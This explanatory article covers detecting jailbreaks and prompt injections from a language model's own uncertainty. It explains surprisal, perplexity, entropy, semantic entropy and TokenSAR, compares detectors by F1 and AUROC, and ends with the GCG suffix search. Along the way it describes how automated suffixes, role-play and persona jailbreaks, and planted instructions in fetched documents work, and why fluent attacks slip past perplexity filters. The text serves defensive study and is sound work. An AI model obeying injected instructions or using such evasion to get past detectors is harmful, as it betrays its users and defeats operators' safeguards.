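# Language-model uncertainty as a sign of adversarial prompts

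## What is a manipulated prompt, and how is a detector judged?

A large language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots write their replies by using these predictions repeatedly. Developers also train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions on building a weapon. Some people look for wordings that get past this training, and others plant instructions in web pages or emails, hoping a chatbot will follow them. Since 2023, researchers have been testing a way to detect such input that needs little computation. It checks the probabilities the model assigns while processing the text and treats unusual values as a warning.

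### How a model reads a prompt

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a mapping from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next one. This next-token distribution gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities add up to one.

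Suppose a prompt begins "The capital of France is". The model's distribution over the next word puts most of its weight on "Paris", a little on words like "located", and almost none on "cheese". If the user typed "cheese", software can still look up the probability the model gave that word, because the calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the text. The model produces a distribution at every position, so a prompt of 200 tokens yields about 200 such probabilities before the reply starts. Multiplying them together gives the probability of the whole passage.

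In a chatbot, a system prompt containing the operator's standing instructions usually comes before the user's message, so the probability the model gives the user's first token depends on those instructions. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses the fact that the system prompt stays the same within a deployment, so its values can serve as a sample of what is normal for that model. Most detectors condense the raw probabilities into surprisal (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next), perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal over a text) or entropy (the expected surprisal at a position under the model's probabilities, before the next token is known).

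### Suffixes, stories and planted instructions

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safety training would otherwise make it refuse. Zou and colleagues showed how to generate jailbreaks automatically, with a program that appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The resulting suffixes tended to look like gibberish, and they also worked, to varying degrees, on commercial chatbots that were not used in the search. Later search methods also try to make the suffix read naturally.

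People also write jailbreaks by hand. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) assembles 100 of them, mostly from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. A typical one is fluent and uses a role-play, a persona with special permissions, a hypothetical scenario, or a request spread over several harmless-looking turns. No short string contains the attack, so a filter can't remove it by cutting one out, and the prompt's perplexity is in the range of ordinary text.

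The boundary between the two kinds is unclear. For example, Pratap and colleagues count the output of AutoDAN, a program that generates jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, among the statistically odd strings, while Alshaalan and Rodrigues list AutoDAN among the attacks that aim for natural-sounding text.

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text the model will process so that the model obeys them instead of its user or developer. Direct injection comes through the ordinary user interface. In indirect injection, the subject of *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), the instructions are in outside data that a system fetches while serving an innocent user. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes the underlying design weakness, which is that the model receives the user's request and the fetched document as a single token sequence, with no hard boundary between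 instructions and data. An injected sentence can be polite and ordinary ("forward this message to the following address"), but it is still an attack because its author had no authority to give the order.

### Three classes of prompt

Researchers test detectors on labelled prompts, and the labels vary from paper to paper. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) use three in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*. A benign prompt is a harmless request, such as a question about the benefits of regular exercise. A plain harmful prompt (they call it malicious) openly asks for something the model should refuse, such as software for stalking people. An adversarial prompt makes the same harmful request in disguise. In one of their examples, random colour names interrupt the sentence and the prompt asks for an answer in the voice of an evil villain.

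A well-trained model already refuses most plain harmful prompts, so a manipulation detector gains little by flagging them, and if it does flag them, it may be reacting to the subject rather than the disguise. Studies differ in which groups of prompts they compare. Rubenbauer and colleagues compare successful adversarial prompts with everything else. Alshaalan and Rodrigues compare harmful requests that have a suffix attached with ordinary questions, so their two groups differ in topic as well as in the suffix. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) write of jailbreaks throughout *What Intermediate Layers Know*, but their harmful prompts come from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, three standard collections of harmful requests. They therefore largely compare plain harmful prompts with benign ones, so a high score in their study is only indirect evidence about manipulation.

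Benign prompts can be easy or hard for a detector to classify. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) sorts prompts by whether they are harmful or benign and whether they are plain or adversarial. Its adversarial benign prompts are harmless requests that a language model has rewritten using jailbreak tactics. Other benign prompts are plain but touch on a forbidden subject. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calls these pseudo-malicious prompts and gives the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Aggressively tuned detectors tend to flag such questions.

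Researchers also have to decide whether an attack must succeed to count. A model may process a planted instruction and still carry on with its task, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injection and its success as separate events. Rubenbauer and colleagues count only the adversarial prompts that the model went on to answer, while Nikolenko and colleagues do not check the replies. Neither choice is wrong, but they can produce very different results for the same model. When Rubenbauer and colleagues tried 50 adversarial prompts on Falcon3 7B, none succeeded, so under their rule there were no attacks for the detector to find.

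### The idea under test

If manipulation makes a text unlike ordinary writing, the model should give its tokens low probabilities. If it makes the model behave unusually, the probability distributions from which the model generates its reply should change too. Rubenbauer and colleagues expect the model to be more uncertain when it replies to a disguised harmful request. They argue that safety training makes a model confident when it refuses an openly harmful request and that harmless questions are familiar to it, but a disguised harmful request fits neither pattern.

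Using a model's own uncertainty to detect attacks is attractive partly because nobody has to collect attacks beforehand. The usual alternative is a guard model, a separate model that developers train to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Its performance depends on what its training data covered, and it adds a second model run to each request, whereas the main model computes its probabilities anyway. But text can be improbable for innocent reasons, such as an unusual language or a technical subject, and a patient attacker can write attacks in ordinary prose.

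### From a score to a decision

A detector gives each prompt a score, such as its perplexity, and flags every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign prompts. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set theirs at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful prompt in AdvBench. The filter then caught practically all of the optimised suffixes they tried, on five models, but it also flagged 6 to 9 per cent of benign prompts, depending on the version. Rubenbauer and colleagues instead used the 75th percentile of the scores for benign prompts, so about a quarter of those prompts are flagged by design.

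Their results for Llama 3 8B make a convenient worked example. The test had 150 prompts, 50 from each class, and all 50 adversarial prompts succeeded. Their detector, SENTRY, computes its score from the probabilities behind the first ten tokens of the reply. They compared it with a small guard model, Llama Guard 3 1B. The counts below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Detector | Attacks flagged (of 50) | Other prompts flagged (of 100) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
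|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENTRY | 50 | 19 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 25 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Recall, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. It is 50 of 50 for SENTRY and 25 of 50 for the guard model. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, which is 50 of 69 for SENTRY and 25 of 29 for the guard model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

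SENTRY wins comfortably on F1, but it raised 19 false alarms to the guard model's 4, and F1 ignores the prompts that a detector correctly lets through. The guard model also had only ten tokens of reply to judge, which is very little for a model of that kind. The table omits the false positive rate, the share of benign prompts that a detector wrongly flags, because its "other prompts" mix benign prompts with plain harmful ones. The rate can be estimated from the choice of threshold. If a quarter of the 50 benign prompts score above the threshold, 12 or 13 of SENTRY's 19 false alarms were on harmless questions, a false positive rate of about 25 per cent. Precision also depends on the share of prompts that are attacks, and the one in three used here is far more than a public chatbot is likely to receive.

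F1 can mislead in another way. On a balanced set, a detector that flags every prompt has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the perplexity of the whole prompt on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts, and it got the same F1 on each of six models.

The problem showed up in the detector's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the chance that a random attack scores above a random benign prompt. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, 0.5 means guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank benign prompts as more suspicious than attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51 in that test.

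AUROC has the advantage of not depending on any one threshold, but this is also a weakness because a working detector has to use one. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that reads a model's inner layers against 500 prompts from one family of suffix attacks on Llama 3. Its AUROC was 0.918, but with the threshold set to allow 5 per cent false positives, it caught only one of the 500 attacks (0.2 per cent).

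Both numbers are correct. An AUROC of 0.918 means that, on average, an attack outscored about 92 per cent of benign prompts. If the attacks' scores cluster together, roughly 8 per cent of benign prompts still score higher, so a threshold that flags only the top few per cent of benign prompts misses the attacks. On Llama 2, the same detector caught only 11 per cent of the family at a false positive rate of 5.4 per cent but all of it at 7.6 per cent. Tehabsim and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the share of each attack family caught at a stated, low false positive rate, with AUROC as a supplement.

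### Why the benign prompts can decide the result

All of these measures depend on which benign prompts the attacks are compared with. Whole-prompt perplexity performed near chance by design, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked benign prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks, so that no threshold could tell the groups apart. In a separate experiment, they kept the same 724 attacks and replaced the benign prompts with ones of increasingly high perplexity. The AUROC of a detector that looks for the most surprising stretch of 15 tokens fell from 0.81 to 0.73 and then to 0.67. At the last step, with the threshold chosen to maximise F1, the detector flagged 99 per cent of the benign prompts.

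Nikolenko and colleagues saw a larger swing in AUROC when they changed the benign prompts. Their score measures how steadily entropy rises or falls across a prompt at a middle layer of the network. Against two everyday benign collections, its average AUROC was 0.94 on Llama, 0.94 on Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma. Against the benign half of JailbreakBench, whose harmless prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones, the averages dropped to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.44. They attribute the drop to overlap between the harmful and benign prompts, but overlap alone would give an AUROC near 0.5. On Llama, the AUROC for StrongREJECT was 0.09, which is close to perfect separation in the wrong direction. The score seems to follow how a prompt is put together more than whether it is harmful, and they agree. They have not yet compared it with simple baselines such as prompt length or topic.

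*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) found that a perplexity detector tended to rate benign prompts as more suspicious than hand-written jailbreaks, probably because the jailbreaks read smoothly and the benign prompts were less predictable.

The choice of benign prompts also affects the detector's threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues used Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions, to choose thresholds that should have flagged 5 per cent of benign prompts. With those thresholds, a perplexity detector gave false alarms on 12 to 17 per cent of messages from real users in ToxicChat, depending on the model. Setting the thresholds on real users' messages instead reduced false alarms to around 5 per cent, but it also lowered the average share of attacks caught from 23–36 per cent to 12–25 per cent.

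## What does "uncertainty" mean for a language model?

All the detectors start from the model's next-token distributions. Some use only the probability of the token that appeared, while others use the whole distribution regardless of which token appeared. Papers call both "uncertainty", and they also use the word for properties of whole replies and of what the replies mean.

### Surprisal, perplexity and entropy

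For the token at position t in a text x, surprisal is

surprisal(xₜ) = −ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given" and the tokens after it are the text so far. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and surprisal rises without limit as the probability approaches zero. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the surprisal of a passage is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Some papers use base 2 and report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

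For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

perplexity(x) = exp( (1/T) × Σₜ surprisal(xₜ) )

A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, each token in the text was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Entropy uses the whole next-token distribution. At position t it is

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ln p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Each term is a token's surprisal multiplied by its probability, which makes the sum an expected surprisal. It is 0 when one token has all the probability. Its maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which it reaches when all tokens are equally likely.

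A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show how surprisal and entropy differ. The values below are in nats.

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Surprisal if the likeliest token appears | Surprisal if another token appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 4.61 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

In the top row, the model is confident about the next token, so the entropy is low, but a token with probability 0.01 still has a surprisal of 4.61. In the bottom row, the entropy is as high as it can be, yet no token has a high surprisal.

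Averaging can hide this difference. If ten positions all have the top-row distribution, and the likeliest token appears at nine of them and a 0.01 token at the other, the average surprisal is 0.49 and the perplexity is 1.6. Ten positions with the bottom-row distribution have a perplexity of 4 whichever tokens appear. The first passage therefore looks more ordinary by perplexity, even though its highest single surprisal is greater (4.61 against 1.39).

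Entropy and surprisal also differ in timing. The entropy at a position depends only on the earlier text, so a strange token raises the surprisal at its own position but can affect the entropy only from the next position on. Alshaalan and Rodrigues argue that entropy is worth watching even when no token looks strange, because a high-entropy position has many plausible continuations. An attacker there has more tokens to choose from without making the text less fluent.

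### Surprisal relative to entropy

In ordinary text, surprisal tends to be high where entropy is high. This follows from the definitions when the model predicts well, meaning that the tokens at a given kind of position appear about as often as its probabilities imply. Their average surprisal is then about equal to the entropy. In the top row of the table, 97 tokens in 100 would have a surprisal of 0.03 and three would have 4.61, for an average of 0.17. Both values are usually low after "The capital of France is" and higher at the start of a new sentence.

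An optimised suffix can break this link, because its tokens may be very improbable even at positions where the model gives nearly all the probability to something else. One proposed score, S2 (short for "surprise-surprise"), measures the gap:

S2(xₜ) = ( surprisal(xₜ) − Hₜ ) ÷ ln |V|

Here |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Dividing by log |V|, the largest possible entropy, puts models with different vocabularies on a similar scale. If tokens were drawn from the model's own probabilities, S2 would average zero. It is negative when a token was easier to predict than expected at its position and positive when it was harder. S2 has no upper limit in theory because surprisal has none.

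In the top row of the table, the surprisal of a token with probability 0.01 exceeds the entropy by 4.44 nats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this gap would give an S2 of 0.41. In the bottom row, every token has an S2 of zero. On GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, ordinary text had S2 values around 0, while many tokens in optimised suffixes had values between 0.5 and 1.

Raw surprisal is high for any text that is hard to predict, such as a list of surnames. S2 subtracts the model's entropy, which is also high in such a list, and this removes much of the false signal. But the subtraction can also remove a true signal, because if a fluent suffix has a run of high-entropy positions with a reasonably likely token at each, surprisal and entropy rise together and S2 stays near zero. A detector that uses entropy alone could still flag the run.

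### Improbable text and abnormal text

The simplest way to use surprisal is to flag any text whose average surprisal is too high. This assumes that a model gives lower probabilities to material unlike its training data, an assumption that can fail badly in image generators. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The average surprisal was 3.46 bits per pixel value for new CIFAR-10 photographs and only 2.39 for the house numbers, so the model gave higher probabilities to the unfamiliar images than to images of the kind it was trained on.

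A model trained on house numbers did not favour CIFAR-10, so the effect ran in only one direction. The effect also appeared in two other types of model. One, PixelCNN, predicts each value in an image from the values before it, much as a language model predicts tokens.

One explanation starts from the fact that the most probable outcome of a random process can be one that almost never happens. If each of 1,000 positions has four possible tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the most probable passage repeats the most likely token 1,000 times and has an average surprisal of 0.03. A model sampling from these probabilities would produce that passage less than once in a trillion attempts. Nearly all the passages it produced would contain about 30 of the rarer tokens and have an average surprisal close to the entropy, 0.17. Information theorists call the collection of such outcomes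 the typical set.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. It accepts a batch of inputs as normal if

| average surprisal − entropy of the model's distribution | ≤ ε

so a batch can fail for being too probable as well as for being too improbable. They estimated the entropy by averaging surprisal over the training data and set the tolerance ε by resampling held-out data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42 per cent of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while rejecting about 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 batches.

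The typicality test failed when two collections happened to have similar surprisals. A PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters nearly the same surprisals as new pictures of clothing, and the test caught only 1 per cent of the letter batches, even with 25 images in each. S2 is based on a similar comparison, but the typicality test compares an average with one fixed entropy, while S2 uses the entropy at each position and keeps the sign of the difference.

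Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offered a simpler explanation, which covers discrete data such as text as well as images. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) Suppose texts come from a source Q and a model P scores them. Then

average surprisal = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

H(Q) is the entropy of the source, which measures how varied its texts are. KL(Q ‖ P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal caused by differences between the model's probabilities and the source's. Only the divergence indicates whether the texts are unfamiliar to the model, but a detector measures the sum of the two.

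In an invented example, varied benign prompts might have an entropy of 3.0 nats per token and a divergence of 0.2, for an average surprisal of 3.2. Attacks built from a repetitive template might have an entropy of 1.5 and a divergence of 1.5, for an average surprisal of 3.0. The attacks have lower surprisal even though their distribution differs much more from the model's.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also object to the typicality test because it accounts for the entropy of the training data but not of the incoming data, so two very different sources can still produce the same average surprisal. They prefer to subtract the surprisal that a second, reference model gives to the same input. The entropy of the incoming data, H(Q), appears in both averages and cancels, leaving KL(Q ‖ P) − KL(Q ‖ R), where P is the original model and R is the reference model. This works only if the reference model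 fits abnormal inputs about as well as normal ones.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set account and blame models that have learned the training distribution badly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that the decomposition gives this view some support. If the training images and the abnormal images never overlapped, the divergence would be infinite for a perfect model, which would give the abnormal images no probability. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which abnormal inputs matter. A prompt detector that needs no examples of attacks therefore still relies on some assumption about what attacks look like.

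Two further arguments concern continuous data. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even a perfect model's densities can be misleading, because rewriting an image in different coordinates changes its probability density without changing the image. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that a model can give a high density to a region so thin that it contains almost no probability, and that this happens only when the abnormal data are simpler than the training data. Neither argument transfers directly to prompts, because a sequence of tokens has a probability rather than a density, and renaming the tokens doesn't change that probability.

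The pattern of simple inputs getting high probabilities is more likely to carry over. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, examined it by adding random noise to images. When they raised the entropy of the house numbers alone by adding enough noise, the AUROC of Glow's probabilities climbed close to 1. A real detector does not know in advance which images are abnormal, so they then added more noise to images that were less like the training images.

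The ranking improved even when the researchers gave the model only the noise, without the image. They conclude that the ranking depends more on entropy than on content. In that version, however, most of the detection came from the similarity measure that set the amount of noise.

These experiments used images, so they cannot show how often prompts behave this way. But they explain why flagging prompts with high perplexity may be the wrong way to detect smooth, formulaic attacks. The hand-written jailbreaks in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* may be an example.

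### Uncertainty about a whole reply

The surprisal of a complete reply is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, −ln p(reply | prompt). To measure how uncertain a model is about what to reply, researchers need to consider the other replies it could have given. The textbook quantity is the entropy over all of them:

H(Y | x) = −Σᵧ p(y | x) ln p(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, and y runs over every possible reply. This sum has too many terms to calculate directly, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token replies. Researchers therefore sample several replies according to the model's probabilities and average their surprisals. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this estimate is difficult because rare replies with very large surprisals dominate it.

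Length is another difficulty because every additional token adds surprisal, so long replies look more uncertain than short ones. Many papers divide by the number of tokens, which assumes that uncertainty doesn't depend on length. Kuhn and colleagues note that this has worked in practice but has little theoretical support. Length matters for detecting jailbreaks because refusals are usually short.

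The main contribution of Kuhn and colleagues deals with wording. A model may be undecided between "Paris is France's capital" and "France's capital is Paris", but this is hardly uncertainty in any useful sense. Their semantic entropy ignores such differences. It groups replies that mean the same thing into clusters, adds up the probabilities in each cluster, and calculates the entropy over the clusters:

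SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) ln p(c | x), where p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x) over the replies s in cluster c

Their example is the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, and the semantic entropy is the same because the answers all differ in meaning. If the replies are "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1), the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but the first two replies mean the same thing, so they form one cluster with probability 0.9 and the semantic entropy falls to 0.33.

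Kuhn and colleagues grouped replies into clusters using a smaller language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Two replies share a cluster if each implies the other, given the question. When they checked 300 of these judgements by hand, the model was right 92.7 per cent of the time on one question-answering collection and 95.5 per cent on another.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) brought the method to a wider audience in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They rescaled the cluster probabilities to add up to one, because dividing by length can push the total above one. They also introduced a version that needs no probabilities and just counts replies. If nine of ten sampled replies are Paris and one is London, the result is again 0.33. If all ten differ in meaning, it is ln 10, or 2.30.

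Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for ordinary entropy over the replies. The result depends on how the replies are clustered, however. In one example, the replies agreed on when a television service launched, but some gave the full date and others only the year, so the method put them in different clusters and wrongly indicated uncertainty.

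Both papers aimed to catch wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues target what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They say the method does not address models that are confidently wrong because their training systematically produced dangerous behaviour. This limit would matter for jailbreaks as well, because semantic entropy would be low if a manipulated prompt led a model to give the same harmful answer every time.

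### TokenSAR

Semantic entropy requires several replies, while TokenSAR reduces the effect of wording within a single reply by giving more weight to the tokens that carry its meaning. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced TokenSAR after finding that unimportant tokens contributed much of the surprisal in model answers. In the paper's example, a model replies "density of an object" to a question about the ratio of mass to volume. Only "density" answers the question, but "of" can add a great deal of surprisal.

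The calculation has three steps. For each token zᵢ in a reply s to a prompt x, software deletes the token and uses a separate model to measure how similar the shortened text is to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The token's relevance is one minus that similarity:

R(zᵢ) = 1 − | similarity( x with s, x with s minus zᵢ ) |

It then divides each relevance by the sum of all of them, so that the weights add up to one. Finally it uses these weights to average the surprisals:

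TokenSAR = Σᵢ [ R(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ R(zⱼ) ] × surprisal(zᵢ)

Suppose the four words of "density of an object" are single tokens with surprisals of 0.3, 2.4, 0.6 and 0.5 and weights of 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. The plain average is 0.95, mostly because of the high surprisal of "of", while TokenSAR, the weighted sum, is 0.44. If "density" had been the improbable word instead, the weighting would have raised the score above the plain average.

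TokenSAR predicted whether answers were right only slightly better than unweighted surprisal did, with an average AUROC of 0.678 compared with 0.675 over eight combinations of model and question set. Another version from Duan and colleagues did better, at 0.727, but it needs several whole replies to compare, while TokenSAR needs only one. Rubenbauer and colleagues adapted TokenSAR for SENTRY and left the prompt out of the similarity comparison to save computation.

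### Three meanings of "predictive entropy"

The name SENTRY comes from "semantic entropy", but the detector uses TokenSAR and does not cluster replies. The papers use the term "predictive entropy" even less consistently, for at least three quantities.

| Source | What "predictive entropy" refers to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues; Farquhar and colleagues | The average surprisal over all possible replies to a prompt | Several sampled replies |
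| Duan and colleagues; Rubenbauer and colleagues | The surprisal of one generated reply | One reply |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | The entropy of the next-token distribution at one position and one layer of the network | The prompt only |

In the example with Paris, Rome and London, the textbook predictive entropy is 0.94 whichever reply the model gives. The surprisal of a single reply is 0.69 for Paris, 0.92 for Rome and 2.30 for London, and the average of these, weighted by the replies' probabilities, is 0.94. A detector that samples only one short reply therefore has a very rough estimate of the textbook value. Averaging over several replies gives a better estimate, and Duan and colleagues do this when they use predictive entropy as a baseline.

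Surprisal also depends on how the software chooses tokens. If it always takes the likeliest token, the surprisal at each position cannot exceed the entropy and will usually be lower. If it samples, an unlikely token can push the surprisal far above the entropy, as with the 0.01 token in the four-token example. A high score could therefore come from one unlikely token, even if the model's distributions were narrow throughout. A report of "higher entropy" under attack needs to be checked against the formula used, and results based on different definitions of predictive entropy are not directly comparable.

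### What a measure looks at

Besides the uncertainty formula, a detector's designer chooses which text to score, which model scores it, and whether to keep the values for each position separate or combine them.

| Measure | Text | Scoring model | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Usually the prompt | The target model or a separate one | Average over all tokens |
| Windowed perplexity | Prompt | The target model or a separate one | Highest average over a short stretch |
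| S2 | Prompt | The target model or a separate one | One token at a time |
| Next-token entropy | Prompt or reply | Usually the target model | One position, or a trend over many |
| TokenSAR | One reply | The target model, plus a similarity model | Weighted average over the reply |
| Semantic entropy | Several replies | The target model, plus a model that compares meanings | Whole replies |

Scoring the prompt lets a detector stop an attack before the model answers, but the score measures the attacker's text rather than the model's response. Scoring the reply shows how the model responded, but requires generating at least part of an answer first.

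Scoring a prompt with the target model, the one under attack, adds almost no computation. A separate model is needed when the target's provider does not reveal probabilities. That model may be smaller, handle fewer languages and lack the system prompt, so it could assign a low probability to a Finnish question that is routine for the target. Its entropy does not measure the target's uncertainty.

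Even a single model offers several distributions. Nikolenko and colleagues read distributions from inner layers with a technique called the logit lens. Each layer represents the text as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every position. The logit lens takes the hidden state h at layer ℓ and applies the final step that normally turns the last layer's output into probabilities:

p at layer ℓ = softmax( W × h )

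W is the model's table for converting a hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The entropy formula then applies as before. This distribution is provisional because the remaining layers have not yet processed the hidden state, and its entropy can differ greatly from the entropy at the output.

Combining the uncertainty values from different token positions gives a single score that is easier to compare with a threshold, but each method discards information. An average dilutes the effect of a short attack in a long prompt, while a single rare name or typing error can raise the maximum. A trend score depends on the order of the values, not their overall level, so two prompts with the same average entropy can get opposite scores if entropy rises in one and falls in the other.

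### Missing knowledge and genuine ambiguity

Statisticians also classify uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the data allow several outcomes, as with a coin toss, and more training examples would not narrow them down. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information and would shrink if the model had seen more relevant data. The usual argument for these detectors is about epistemic uncertainty. Rubenbauer and colleagues, for example, base their prediction about disguised requests partly on the rarity of such sequences in the training data.

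To separate the two causes, researchers can compare several models that all fit the training data. They calculate the entropy of the models' averaged probabilities and subtract the average of the models' individual entropies:

epistemic uncertainty = H( average of the models' distributions ) − average of H( each model's distribution )

The difference is a form of mutual information, and it measures how much the models disagree. Suppose two models both give heads and tails a probability of 0.5. The averaged distribution has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does each model, so the epistemic part is 0 and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Now suppose one model is certain of heads and the other is certain of tails. The averaged distribution still has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but each model's own entropy is 0, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

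A detector that reads one model's next-token distribution has only that model's entropy, so it cannot do the subtraction that separates the two causes of uncertainty. If the distribution is split evenly between two tokens, its entropy is 0.69 nats whether the text could go either way or the model has learned too little to tell. Some of the entropy may also come from a choice between two phrasings of the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues avoided mutual information because it is hard to estimate for very large models. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not separate the two causes either.

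Rubenbauer and colleagues say that SENTRY quantifies epistemic uncertainty, but its formula, a weighted average of surprisals from one reply by one model, does not support that reading. They also associate perplexity filters on prompts with aleatoric uncertainty, which is debatable, since a prompt can be improbable because the training data contained little like it. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the two kinds of uncertainty are intertwined and that SENTRY can be seen as covering both, which fits the formula better.

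Harmless requests with many good answers are the hardest cases for a detector. A reply to "write the first line of a short story" can begin in many ways, so the entropy at its first token may be high even if the model was trained on thousands of stories. The first token of a reply to a harmful request in an unusual disguise may have the same entropy because the training data contained few requests like it.

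## Does the perplexity of a whole prompt give an attack away?

A detector that scores the reply has trouble with harmless requests that have many good answers. A perplexity filter avoids this by scoring only the prompt and flagging it if the perplexity of the whole text is too high. Researchers first tried this against jailbreaks in 2023, soon after Zou and colleagues published their method for generating adversarial suffixes.

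### Why the search produces gibberish

The method from Zou and colleagues is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The program starts with a placeholder suffix, such as 20 exclamation marks, and a target, which is the agreeable opening it wants the model to write. At each step it uses the model's gradients, which estimate how the target's probability would change if a token changed, to draw up a shortlist of replacements for every position. It then tries a sample of these swaps and keeps the best one. The quantity it minimises is

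−ln p(target | request, suffix)

The formula gives the surprisal of the target and does not include the surprisal of the suffix, so the search does not penalize improbable suffixes.

Fluent suffixes are also extremely rare among the possible ones. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. If ordinary writing offered about 30 plausible tokens at each position, only about 10³⁰ of those suffixes would read naturally. The program would also have trouble keeping a suffix fluent, because it changes one token at a time, and swapping a single word in a grammatical sentence usually breaks it.

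The same kind of search works for harmless purposes, which makes its results easier to study. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, cite the string "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect". Several models are more likely to explain how stars form when given this string than when asked "What leads to the creation of new stars?" For their own experiments, they recorded how the open model Pythia-6.9B continued passages from Wikipedia. For each continuation, they used a variant of GCG to search for ten tokens that made the model write exactly the same text, and they studied 208 of the resulting prompts.

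Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in these prompts never occur in the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. But the last token and the start of the continuation form a pair about as common as neighbouring tokens in natural text. Replacing that last token almost always ruined the continuation.

Many of the other tokens hardly matter. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73 per cent of the prompts without changing the continuation, probably because the search has to fill a length fixed in advance. Of the tokens that remained, 76 per cent had at least one substitute that worked equally well, and some could be swapped for hundreds of unrelated tokens. Such filler raises a prompt's perplexity but contributes little to its effect. These prompts were not jailbreaks. Five other models, including one trained to follow instructions, gave similar results.

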